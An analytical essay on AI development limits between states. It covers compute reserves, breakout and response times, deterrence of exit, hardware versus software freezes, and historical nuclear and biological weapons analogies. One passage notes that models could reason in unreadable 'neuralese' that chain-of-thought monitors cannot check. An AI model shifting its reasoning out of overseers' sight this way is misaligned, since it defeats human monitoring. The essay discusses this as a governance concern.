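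Quinlan's objection is weaker for an AI limit, because two governments that had spent years bargaining over chip counts would be unlikely to forget about each other's chips. A more serious problem is that an AI reserve lets its owner reach the same capability only some months later, and nobody knows whether the second party to build a very powerful AI would be nearly as safe as the first. Schell's aggressor, by contrast, faced nuclear destruction, and a handful of rebuilt warheads could do it terrible harm even if it had hundreds.

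### Countries that could build a bomb

Schell's disarmed world has never existed, but many countries have been able to build a nuclear bomb and have not done so. Political scientists call these countries latent. The usual test is whether a country has a working plant for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, because getting enriched uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of building a bomb. If the capacity to arm deters, other states should attack latent countries less often than similar countries without that capacity.

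*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents a dataset covering 1939 to 2012, in which 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons and only ten of them went on to acquire the weapons. Other states seemed less likely to target countries with this latent capacity in militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Fuhrmann and Tkach called this result preliminary.

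Mehta and Whitlark (2017) used a different research design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They counted violent disputes and found no significant link between latency and being attacked. The United States was more likely to impose sanctions on latent countries, and latent countries started more disputes.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a capacity to arm might discourage threats and shows of force without preventing actual fighting. The countries in the data are also unusual. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 countries that have been latent at some time. Ten of them acquired nuclear weapons and 17 others had a weapons program, so only five were interested purely in energy. Long-standing rivalries, alliances and economic strength explain who becomes latent much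 better than energy needs do. A country with a dangerous neighbor is likely to face more attacks whatever plants it builds, so in a simple comparison the plants would wrongly appear to be the cause. Economic strength could bias the comparison the other way, if rivals are reluctant to attack rich countries.

Fuhrmann tries to address this problem in *Influence Without Arms* (2024). The book's statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards*, uses a design meant to separate the effect of becoming latent from the effect of whatever led a country to seek the capability. It examines fatal disputes, international crises, other states' foreign policy positions, and US troop deployments. Fuhrmann concludes that latency strengthens deterrence and brings influence but also triggers conflict and arms races, depending largely on what the country seems to intend. According to NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025),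 a summary of a talk by Fuhrmann, adversaries tend to adopt friendlier policies toward countries with restrained programs, while countries actively pursuing a bomb face opposition and sometimes preventive strikes. Researchers still disagree about whether latent countries start more conflicts, as *When personalism matters* (2024) notes.

These studies bear only indirectly on whether a party would leave an AI limit, because they measure attacks, crises and diplomatic alignment rather than withdrawals from agreements. A country able to build nuclear weapons can respond to an attack by threatening to build one and perhaps use it, which is a much graver threat than catching up in AI. Many of the countries in the data also had no mutual limit with the rival they hoped to deter, and some of those rivals already had nuclear weapons.

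The closest nuclear parallel is a country that tries to stop a rival from arming by threatening to arm in return. Fuhrmann argues that this is the only kind of latent deterrence that can work against arming, because nobody would believe a threat to answer the building of a bomb with a nuclear attack. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. By 1967 Israel was widely thought to have its first bomb, and Egypt never built one. But Egypt had little nuclear industry at the time, so the case is better evidence about empty threats than about threats backed by a real ability to build weapons.

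### What the rival can see

A rival may overlook a capability that isn't secret. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could probably have built a bomb in about the same time, and Fuhrmann thinks Belgium might have been faster. Yet other governments worried about Argentina and gave little thought to Belgium. Argentina was working on uranium enrichment and announced in November 1983 that it had succeeded, while Belgium had closed its plutonium plant in 1974. The CIA had considered the possibility of a Belgian bomb in the late 1950s, when Belgium was planning that plant.

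For an AI limit, this suggests that a declared reserve might deter better than a larger number of chips doing commercial work. B's intelligence service would surely know about A's commercial data centers, but B's leaders might not think of them as something A could use to respond to an exit. A sealed hall that the treaty lists as A's reserve would be harder for them to ignore.

Even then, A's reconstitution time would depend partly on weights, methods and skills that inspectors can hardly see. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why states would resist closer inspection. Civilian and military uses of AI are so intertwined, and often so alike, that monitoring them means looking into a country's economic and military secrets. B therefore has to estimate how long A would need. If A can reconstitute in six months but B believes it would need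 18, B expects a lead of 14 months and may leave for a lead it would not get.

A has an obvious motive to exaggerate how quickly it could resume, so announcing a short time would not help much. It could instead, for example, let B's inspectors watch technicians power up a mothballed data hall and run a permitted job on it. This would show that the chips and cables work, but not that A's researchers still know how to train a frontier model. A itself may not know whether they do, as the long struggle to restart American plutonium pit production suggests.

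### Whether the threat is believable

B may see the reserve and still doubt that A would use it, as Japan doubted that the United States would pay to use its shipyards. Spending money on readiness can reduce such doubts. Fuhrmann compares an enrichment plant to a military alliance because both cost enough that a government with no serious purpose would not bother with them. By this standard, stored chips that earn nothing are a stronger signal than chips that serve customers, because the owner would have bought the second kind anyway. The expense shows that A takes the possibility of resuming seriously, but B can't tell from it whether A would resume only in response to B's exit.

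An AI limit adds a difficulty that the naval treaties lacked. A government presumably signs such a limit because it thinks unrestricted AI could be catastrophic, so by threatening to resume, it threatens to run the risk it signed the agreement to avoid. The MIRI draft is the extreme case because it defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity. A government that accepted this view would not want to build superintelligence even if B started first, and B could work that out.

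Nuclear powers have faced a similar problem for decades. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power could be suicidal, so such threats are believable mainly when the stakes are enormous. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy said that access to the city was too small a reason to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear war, and that the freedom of all Western Europe would have to be at stake.

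The usual reply is that A may fear a rival's dominance more than it fears the technology. Once B has left, A also can't return to the safe world that the agreement was meant to preserve. It has to compare the danger of B racing alone with the danger of both racing, which is probably greater. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security.

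A made-up example shows how the comparison can go either way. A loses 100 points in a catastrophe, and either 50 or 10 points if B dominates it. If no catastrophe happens, resuming halves the chance that B dominates A. In the first two cases, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if B races alone and 20 percent if both race. In the last case, the risks are 90 and 95 percent.

| Case | A's expected loss if it stays out | A's expected loss if it resumes | Better choice for A |
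|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate AI risk, dominance costs 50 | 55 | 40 | Resume |
| Moderate AI risk, dominance costs 10 | 19 | 24 | Stay out |
| Extreme AI risk, dominance costs 50 | 95 | 96.25 | Stay out |

The reply works in the first case, where A dreads B's dominance and thinks it would probably survive a race. It fails in the last case, because a race would leave A so little future in which to avoid being dominated. The governments most convinced that AI is deadly therefore have the least believable threat to resume. They would have to rely on other ways of stopping B, such as sanctions.

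A's threat doesn't have to be certain to work. Suppose B values a long lead at 10 points, staying under the limits at 6, and a close race at 2. If B thinks A has an even chance of responding quickly, leaving is worth 6 points on average, the same as staying. A higher chance should keep B in. A could raise the odds by passing a law that automatically lifts its own restrictions when B leaves. Nuclear strategists call this tactic brinkmanship, in which a government makes a dangerous threat more believable by giving up some control over whether it is carried out. An automatic restart would also go ahead if A had misread what B was doing.

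### A rival that would rather race

In that example, B ranks the limits below a long lead but above a close race. The argument for deterrence holds only for a rival with this ordering. If B prefers the limits even to a long lead, A needs no reserve to keep it in. If B values a close race at 7 points and the limits at 6, it will leave however well A prepares.

A government that voluntarily signs an AI limit probably prefers it to a race when it signs, but its preferences can change, as Japan's did between 1922 and 1934. An election, a coup, or a technical advance that seemed to make powerful AI safe could cause a similar change.

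The last possibility is a problem for the whole argument. A government that has stopped believing in the danger is more likely to leave, and the prospect of a risky race deters it less. Against such a government, A would have to rely on denial, which means reconstituting quickly enough to erase the lead.

Making the limits more attractive would help too. Mueller lists rewards and reassurance alongside denial and punishment as ways to prevent attacks on AI projects, and the same approach could apply to exit. If A shared the benefits of permitted AI, so that B valued the agreement at 8 points instead of 6 and a close race still at 2, B would stay as long as it thought A had more than a one-in-four chance of responding quickly.

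## How reserves shorten every party's breakout time

The calculations so far covered a reserve held by A and its effect on B, but B can build one too. The chips and engineers that let a country respond to a rival's exit also let it exit. When both sides have equal reserves, making those reserves larger doesn't change the leaver's lead, but it shortens the time in which anyone could still stop the race.

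### Two parties with equal reserves

The leaver's lead is still the response delay plus the other side's reconstitution time, minus the leaver's own breakout time. If B leaves and A has the same chips, staff and software, A's reconstitution time equals B's breakout time, so B's lead equals A's response delay. If A takes two months to notice and decide to respond, B gets a two-month lead, whether each country needs two weeks or two years to build the forbidden model.

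The next table uses the same invented figures as before. A country with a reserve needs six months, a country without one needs 18, and the response delay is two months. B is the country that leaves. The last column gives the time between A's decision to respond and B's success.

| Who has a reserve | B's lead | Time left when A decides |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 months | 16 months |
| Only A | None (A finishes 10 months before B) | 16 months |
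| Only B | 14 months | 4 months |
| Both | 2 months | 4 months |

B's lead is two months whether both countries have reserves or neither does. But with reserves, both lose a year in which they could have negotiated, imposed sanctions or prepared. Each government still has a reason to build one, because a reserve improves its own position whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

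The time left keeps falling as reserves improve. Here both countries have the same breakout time and the response delay stays at two months. The last column assumes that A resumes as soon as it decides and works at a steady pace.

| Breakout time of each country | B's lead | Time left when A decides | Share of A's work done when B finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 months | 22 months | 92% |
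| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months | 83% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 67% |
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 33% |
| 2 months | 2 months | None | 0% |
| 1 month | 2 months | None (B finished a month earlier) | 0% |

If B's breakout time is 12 months, A has ten months for diplomacy or for resuming its own work, but if it is two months, A's cabinet reaches its decision on the day B finishes. Once breakout time falls below response delay, nobody can use a reserve in time. A still owns the chips and may still catch up, but B would already have the forbidden AI and might use it to interfere.

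The same two-month lead also becomes more valuable. It is a sixth of a 12-month job, but if the job takes two months, B can finish it and then do as much work again before A finishes.

Past response delays vary so much that the threshold could fall almost anywhere. Kennedy ordered new tests four days after the first Soviet explosion in 1961, and a government that quick could start using its reserve before a rival with a one-week breakout time had finished. The United States was still observing the New START limit more than two years after Russia suspended its participation. With a delay that long, a reserve would be useful only against a rival that needed more than two years to break out. If the rival can break out before the other side responds, more chips don't help the side that stayed in. It needs faster detection, a decision made in advance, or a notice period that the departing party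 respects.

### Compute that accumulates during a slowdown

Reserves may also grow without anyone choosing to enlarge them, because a limit on one part of AI development can leave another part free to expand. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world reaches superintelligence only in 2040. Under Plan A, which the scenario recommends, governments hold software back from around 2030 while companies keep building data centers.

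Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, objected within days. His *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the new data centers to flammable structures that a city builds while it holds a fire outside its gates. The fire represents a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms. Those algorithms make them better researchers, so progress speeds up further, all on existing chips. More chips make the explosion faster because they can run more AI researchers and experiments at once.

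The calculation goes like this:

1. In the scenario, the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030. Three years of this multiply it by roughly 100 by the start of 2033.
2. Growth continues at that rate for one more year and then slows to about 1.6-fold a year. By 2040 the stock has grown roughly 100-fold again, to 10,000 times its size in 2030.
3. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.
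4. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so the explosion goes 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. A 10,000-fold increase is four steps, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, or about 600.

An explosion that would have taken a year on the chips of 2030 would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and about 14 hours after a collapse in 2040 (Davidson rounds this to a day). Both are far shorter than a two-month response delay.

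The growth in compute is the easiest of these assumptions to defend. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. At that pace, it would reach the hundredfold mark late in 2033 instead of at the start of that year, and the 10,000-fold mark before 2038. But growth may slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase adds about a year to the time it takes to plan and build the hardware, which would delay the hundredfold mark to around the end of 2035.

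The factor of five is much less certain. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's first-listed author, gave a best guess in *Plan A* (Larsen 2026) that a developer with a tenth of the compute would go through an intelligence explosion six times more slowly, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. Davidson's argument applies this relationship in reverse, so that each tenfold increase in compute speeds up the explosion. Reaching 2040 takes four such steps, which compounds the uncertainty. The explosion becomes 150 times faster at 3.5 per step and about 4,100 times faster at 8. For 2033, which takes two steps, the figures are 12 and 64, which still turn a year into a month or less.

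No single party would control the whole stock either. In the scenario, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8 percent, but by 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 percent. Suppose that an explosion using every American chip would have taken a year in 2030. With a tenth as many chips, China would have needed about five years. By the same rule, the United States would need 25 hours in 2040 and China 37, so the gap between them would shrink from about four years to half a day.

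Equal reserves are a poor description of 2026, when the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). They fit the last years of Plan A much better, because response delay would then matter more than any remaining difference in chips.

### Whether there would be an explosion to speed up

All of this assumes that better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this with a fixed stock of hardware. It gives about a 60 percent chance that, once AI can do all AI research, more than three years of progress will happen in less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years will. Much depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than the remaining ones get harder to find.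 If it doesn't, progress slows again, and extra chips would probably bring a burst of progress instead of a continuing acceleration.

Many skeptics expect a shortage of chips to prevent an intelligence explosion, because researchers need a lot of compute to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections. The objection weakens if the world's stock of chips grows 100-fold during a slowdown. People who feel safe today because they believe in the bottleneck therefore have the most reason to worry about accumulated compute.

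Davidson makes the same point with two cases. If an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can hardly make matters worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, a failed slowdown could cause a fast explosion that would not otherwise have happened. The world would then have been better off without the deal.

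### Work that more chips cannot hurry

A year of progress can't happen in 14 hours if any necessary step takes a day or more, and some do. Testing how an AI behaves over a week takes a week. Researchers who need the result of one experiment to design the next have to wait for it, however many chips they own. Somebody also has to repair failed equipment.

Training has a limit of this kind too. The steps of a training run have to happen in order, because each adjusts the weights that the next one starts from. Developers can use more chips to process more data within each step, but beyond a certain amount, as Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* explains, the extra data helps less and less. Larger models also need more operations in sequence, so a given run takes a minimum time even with unlimited chips.

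Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for such problems. If a fraction *s* of the work cannot go any faster and everything else goes *k* times faster, the job takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of its original time. Applied to an explosion that would originally have taken a year, this gives:

| Share of the year that cannot be compressed | Duration after a collapse in 2033 (25 times faster) | Duration after a collapse in 2040 (625 times faster) |
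|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |
| 25% | 102 days | 92 days |

If even 10 percent of the original explosion's duration cannot be shortened by adding chips, the 2040 explosion is only about ten times faster than the original, not 600 times, and the second hundredfold increase in chips saves less than two weeks. The figure for 2033 changes much less.

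Work that can't be sped up also preserves less of the response time than one might hope. For the explosion to last long enough for a two-month response, such work would have to make up about a sixth of the original year. Nobody knows the real share, and AI researchers would have every reason to reduce it, for example by running twenty versions of an experiment at once instead of waiting for each result. Davidson uses a factor of five for tenfold compute, rather than ten, which already allows for some wasted effort. But a constant factor can't represent a minimum time, so the figure of 600 is best read as an upper bound, given the other assumptions.

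### Better software for stored chips

A reserve can become more powerful even if nobody adds a chip to it. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the factor were six, and progress continued at that rate during a limit, each stored chip would do 36 times (6 × 6) as much useful work after two years as on the day its owner switched it off.

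A reserve of 100,000 H100s, which needs about 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations, could then match the result of that run in 19 hours. At the slower rate of three, it would take a little over three days. The stored chips still fall behind newer designs, so their owner sees them as an ageing asset even though the breakout time that concerns a rival keeps falling.

A fixed cap on training becomes less restrictive in the same way. After three years of sixfold annual improvement in training efficiency, a party could remain in the agreement and use a run just below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations to reach about the capability that required 2 × 10^26 operations at the start.

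These figures are probably too high for a real limit, because developers find many improvements by running large experiments that the limit would forbid. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats this as a central question about software explosions. If the most important advances show their value only with a lot of compute, software progress depends on hardware.

Plan A would let companies research new algorithms but require them to publish the results. An international consortium would then decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use. Davidson points out that a party that left could start using all the forbidden techniques almost immediately. Suppose B would need four months of research and two months of training to reach the forbidden capability. If the research is already public, B's breakout time drops from six months to two, which is the threshold in the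 earlier example. A's reconstitution time drops by the same amount, so B's lead stays at two months.

"Almost at once" may be too pessimistic. Nobody would have tried the forbidden techniques in a full-sized model, and some would fail there. Publication also has benefits that a secret reserve lacks. A company that has to give away its discoveries has less reason to look for them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, also argues in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that open research would speed up safety work, expose dangerous practices and make an agreement easier to enforce.

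### A growing number of parties

The model above has two countries, but Plan A would let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, partly for fear that a single winner of the race could end up ruling everyone else. Davidson objects that each newcomer with enough chips and software is another project that could start a fast explosion.

The numbers could rise even without such a policy. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations to February 2025 and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Those projections may be too high, since Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below that threshold. They are also counts of models, not developers, and one developer may release many. Still, training runs of this size, which only one company had done in early 2025, will probably become common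 within a few years.

The more parties there are, the more likely it is that at least one leaves, even if each is very reliable. If each has a 2 percent chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaves that year is about 4 percent with two parties, 22 percent with 12, and 45 percent with 30. Real parties are not independent, since a government can restrain all the companies on its territory, and a small party with few chips would take longer to break out. But more parties also mean more sites to watch and more governments to consult before anyone responds, so response delay would probably grow while breakout time fell.

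### Freezing hardware or freezing software

Davidson proposes reversing Plan A. Governments would ban new AI data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, the parties would race with the chips they had when it began, rather than 100 or 10,000 times as many.

The AI Futures Project has a serious reason for preferring the opposite. Developers can make AI more capable by using more compute or by using it more efficiently, and the efficient methods may be harder to supervise. Many current models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, which people and other programs can read for signs of trouble. A model could instead reason in long lists of numbers that people can't understand, which researchers call neuralese, and might achieve more with fewer chips. If readable reasoning takes ten times as much compute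 for the same ability, a world with ten times the chips can require it without giving up ability.

Davidson accepts that growth through compute is probably safer while an agreement holds. But he argues that developers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese, unless the world is to live forever with a forbidden technique that anyone could pick up. Growing hardware is therefore the better choice if the agreement is likely to last, but the freeze is better if it is likely to fail within a few years.

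Secret projects complicate the choice. Algorithms are harder to guard than data centers, and anyone who steals an algorithm can run it on hidden chips. After two years of sixfold annual improvement in algorithms, a hundred H100s in an undeclared warehouse would match 3,600 running the original algorithms. A hardware freeze would also leave fewer chips in the lawful stock, so a hidden stock of a given size would make up more of the world's total. Davidson suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that work only at large scale or only on the chips of lawful projects.

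Davidson leans toward freezing hardware first because it's easier to reverse. If developers find they can't make efficient models safe, governments can lift the freeze and build more data centers, though this would take a while. A government that lets hardware grow first and later finds it can't verify the agreement would have to destroy data centers and factories worth enormous sums. Plan A provides for destroying them if the deal fails, but Davidson doubts that governments would do it.

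The argument is persuasive about data centers, which a government can pay to demolish, but less so about algorithms, because nobody can erase the knowledge of them. Five years of software progress under a hardware freeze would make every existing chip more dangerous, and lifting the freeze would then add new chips. The freeze therefore keeps its advantage only if governments can also keep software progress slow.

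Researchers disagree about how far a hardware freeze would do this by itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In its model, compute spending also drives algorithmic progress, and task length grows in proportion to the growth of compute. Taken to its limit, this would mean that a hardware freeze stops nearly all progress. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which is the danger Davidson wants to contain.

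Larsen replied to Davidson that one of the alternatives worth working out was a version of Plan A that limits compute instead of algorithms. Larsen thought this version might also be easier to enforce.

The same group has since proposed a limit that freezes neither. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose what they use their chips for, let auditors check the figures, and cap the share used to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable. In their illustration, a company cuts this share of its compute from 64 to 19 percent and uses most of the difference to serve customers. All the chips stay in place and in working order, so a company that abandoned the cap could more than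 triple its research compute as quickly as it could reassign them.

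## Mistaken alarms, rearmament races and pre-emptive attack

Reserves leave governments less time to stop a race, even when each judges its rival correctly, and they make correct judgment harder. A reserve can set off the security dilemma, in which one state's precaution looks like a threat to another. In a crisis, a reserve can also give a rival a reason to rush or to attack.

### Telling a precaution from a threat

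In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether preparations for the two look different. A fortress can't invade a neighbor, but tanks are almost equally useful for attack and defense. If the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognize each other and get early warning of aggressive ones. The dilemma is worst when the preparations look alike and moving first is an advantage.

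The naval treaties of 1922 did fairly well on this test. Besides accepting tonnage limits, the United States promised not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. The American and Japanese navies could each defend their home waters but would have struggled to fight near the other's. An AI limit can't rely on distance, because a trained model works equally well from anywhere.

Idle chips fail Jervis's test of whether offensive and defensive preparations can be told apart, since the same data center could be used to exit the limits or to respond to a rival's exit. The number of idle chips may still be evidence of the owner's plans. Suppose that compute is the only bottleneck, and that party B would need six months to reach the forbidden capability, while party A, with half as many chips, would need 12. If A left and B took two months to respond, B would finish in month eight, four months ahead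 of A. A's reserve would therefore be useful as insurance but a poor basis for an exit. However, only one of the two parties can have the smaller reserve, so this reasoning can't reassure both.

Retained staff are no easier to classify. A team would have to practice to stay ready, and rehearsing a large training run looks much like starting one.

Permitted research is more varied. Work on finding hidden data centers or defending networks against AI-assisted hacking is mainly defensive, because it would help a country withstand a rival's exit without bringing it much closer to the forbidden model. Research into cheaper training would bring the country closer to that model. Safety research falls in between, because methods that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful, and a government that learned to control powerful AI might be more willing to build it.

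Governments can also make a reserve less threatening by making it slower to use. Jervis mentions that Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbors', which complicated any attack across the border, including a Russian one. The slow network connections in the MIRI draft would similarly delay an exit by however long rewiring takes, but they would also delay a response to a rival's exit by the same amount.

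### Soviet plants on standby

The Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. In the same years it was building a new network of biological weapons facilities alongside its military one, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*. About 40 facilities operated under Biopreparat, which also did civilian biotechnology. The *Kazakhstan Biological Overview*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls the covert military work there a clear violation of the convention.

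Part of this network was what Soviet planners called mobilization capacity, meaning plants that would start mass production only if war approached. The Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan, founded in 1982, was nominally civilian, but the military ran it. Its staff tested methods for large-scale production of biological agents and wrote the technical instructions, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company “Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center”*.

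The convention forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with the means of delivering them for hostile purposes. It does not ban spare factories as such, which makes this a hard case. An idle vaccine plant would be lawful even though its owner could convert it to make weapons. Stepnogorsk was different because its staff were developing production methods for weapons, so the standby plant was part of the violation even in years when it filled no stockpile.

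Outsiders would have had trouble establishing this. The convention provides for no routine inspections, and much of the equipment had civilian uses. According to CSWMD, a research center at the US National Defense University, even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about the highest-level decisions on biological weapons. An inspector who interviewed them could have learned what the plant did but not what the leadership intended.

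Some former participants in the Soviet biological weapons program have said they believed the United States was secretly continuing its own program, which President Nixon had ended in 1969. If so, they saw their work as a hedge, but they kept it secret, and its discovery damaged trust in the Biological Weapons Convention for years. An AI limit that banned only large training runs would invite the same trouble, because a party could lawfully prepare everything for a forbidden run as long as it didn't start the run.

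### Schelling's nervous world

A reserve that everyone knows about and accepts may still be dangerous in a crisis. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) raised this objection to nuclear abolition and complained that nobody was scrutinizing disarmament as closely as deterrence, which he had studied for decades.

Schelling starts from the fact that former nuclear powers would always be able to rebuild their weapons. He compared them to Switzerland, which he said did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. If a major war seemed likely, each responsible government would have to assume that others were about to rearm, and would start its own program. The first to finish would have strong reasons to use its weapons, or threaten to, before its enemies caught up. It might bomb their rearmament sites or demand that they let its inspectors in, and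 it could sincerely call this self-defense. Schelling concluded that this would be "a nervous world" in which every crisis would be a nuclear crisis.

With AI, the first party to reach the forbidden capability might use it to stop the other from reaching it too. Nobody knows whether it could, but what a government believes about this affects how strongly it must suspect its rival before it leaves the limits. On the invented scale used earlier, B values the limits at 6 points, a close race at 2, and being caught behind after A's exit at 0. B can wait or leave now, and it leaves once it thinks A's exit is more likely than the figure in the last column.

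| Situation | Value to B of leaving first | Value to B of being second | B leaves if it thinks A's exit is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving first only starts a close race | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Leaving first brings a large advantage | 5 | 0 | 17% |
| A close race, and B's reserve is safe from interference | 2 | 1 | 80% |

In all three rows, B likes the limits best and would stay if it trusted A completely. But with a large first-mover advantage, a one-in-five suspicion is enough to make B leave. A would know this, so it would have to worry about being suspected.

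### Replies to Schelling

Bollfrass (2009) replied in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling exaggerates what a handful of bombs can do. Nuclear weapons destroy cities, and destroying cities has not won wars. Governments would have accepted this before they agreed to disarm, and would have set up a quick conventional response to violations, so they would weigh the consequences before rearming. This reply is much weaker for AI. A government would sign an AI limit because it thought the technology was extremely powerful, and that belief would also give it reason to fear a rival getting ahead.

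Other replies depend on how governments would behave during the race. Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that they would plan to launch weapons as fast as they reassembled them. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair expected the first rebuilt forces to stabilize the rest of the process. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010), a former American arms control official, sees no basis for Mazarr's confidence. Ford also points out that if rebuilt forces are stabilizing, that is a reason not to dismantle them.

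A more practical answer is to protect the reserve, so that nobody gains by attacking it. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an early American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed spreading dangerous plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize theirs, and none would get far ahead. Later writers preferred to put the means of rearmament in deep tunnels. Ford objects that the whole chain would have to survive, including factories, stored parts, transport and communications. An armed missile on a submarine at sea has fewer weak points. Schelling raised the same objection to keeping warheads away from their missiles, which he called a perverse kind of dispersal.

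An AI reserve shares this weakness because a restart needs chips, power and staff together. Its weights and code are easier to protect, since the owner can keep copies in many places. But protecting a reserve makes it more useful to a party planning to leave, so B would have good reason to ask why A was moving its chips under a mountain.

Protecting reconstitution capacity from attack also conflicts with inspecting it. Perkovich and Acton point out in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* that Schell wanted governments to disperse their weapons plants in an emergency, but also to open them to intrusive inspection beforehand. Inspections would reveal where the plants were, so an enemy could strike them before they were dispersed. This may matter less for AI, because the largest data centers are already visible to satellites and declaring them would reveal little. Declaring small stores of chips would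 reveal more, because they are easier to hide.

Slower reserves would give governments longer to think. Perkovich and Acton distinguish a virtual arsenal, ready within weeks, from a "surge capability" that takes months. They doubt that a surge capability would do as much to stop a former nuclear power's allies from seeking their own bombs. A slow reserve would also be hard to keep slow. Lodgaard (2009), in *Toward a nuclear-weapons-free world*, expects a "hedging race" in which more countries acquire reserves and each tries to make its own faster. The people who maintain a reserve would encourage this, because their budgets depend on the threat. For AI, those people would include some of the world's largest companies.

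Visible steps help if both sides know what to expect. Schelling recalls that Cold War strategists wanted crisis preparations to be either unnoticeable, and so alarm nobody, or so conspicuous that an enemy could see when they were not happening. A sealed and switched-off hall meets the second standard. Chips serving customers come closer to the first, but B would not be reassured by seeing no change in their use if it couldn't have seen one anyway. A paper from Brookings (2012), an American research institute, calls for an abolition treaty to include clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. With similar rules in an AI limit, B could know which preparations to expect from A, and in what order.

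Monitoring would reduce false alarms, but governments may not want to acknowledge real ones. Ford cites the weapons inspector David Kay, who worried that leaders would avoid finding a violation if admitting it meant rearming. Allied inspectors had ignored German violations of the Versailles treaty between the wars. Such reluctance makes an accidental race less likely but delays the response to a real violation.

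These replies suggest that the world Schelling describes would be less nervous, but they don't refute him. They work best when breakout takes many months, because protection and inspection then have time to work. Once a rival can break out faster than others can respond, the pressure to move first returns.

### Iran's retained capacity

Iran is the fullest test of this argument so far, because it kept a large reserve under an agreement that the other side then left. By 2013 it had installed nearly 20,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American officials estimated that it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. Turning the uranium into a weapon would have taken longer.

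A July 2015 deal with six powers let Iran keep 6,104 centrifuges installed and use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. Iran could enrich to at most 3.67 percent, enough for power reactors but far short of the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and could keep at most 300 kilograms of the product. It sent most of its existing stock abroad and put about 13,000 surplus centrifuges in storage, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them. The stored centrifuges closely resemble the sealed hall of chips that country A kept.

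American negotiators aimed for an Iranian breakout time of about a year. They reasoned that inspectors would notice a violation quickly and that a year would leave time for sanctions or, if those failed, for force. In effect, they chose the size of Iran's reserve by comparing its breakout time with how long they would need to respond.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018, and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran's ability to resume enrichment did not deter him. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while it pressed European governments to make up for the lost trade, then began exceeding them in steps.

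| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds the limits on its stock and on enrichment level |
| November 2019 | Enrichment resumes at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain |
| January 2021 | Iran starts enriching to 20 percent |
| February 2021 | Iran stops allowing the extra inspections agreed in 2015 |
| April 2021 | Iran starts enriching to 60 percent, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant |
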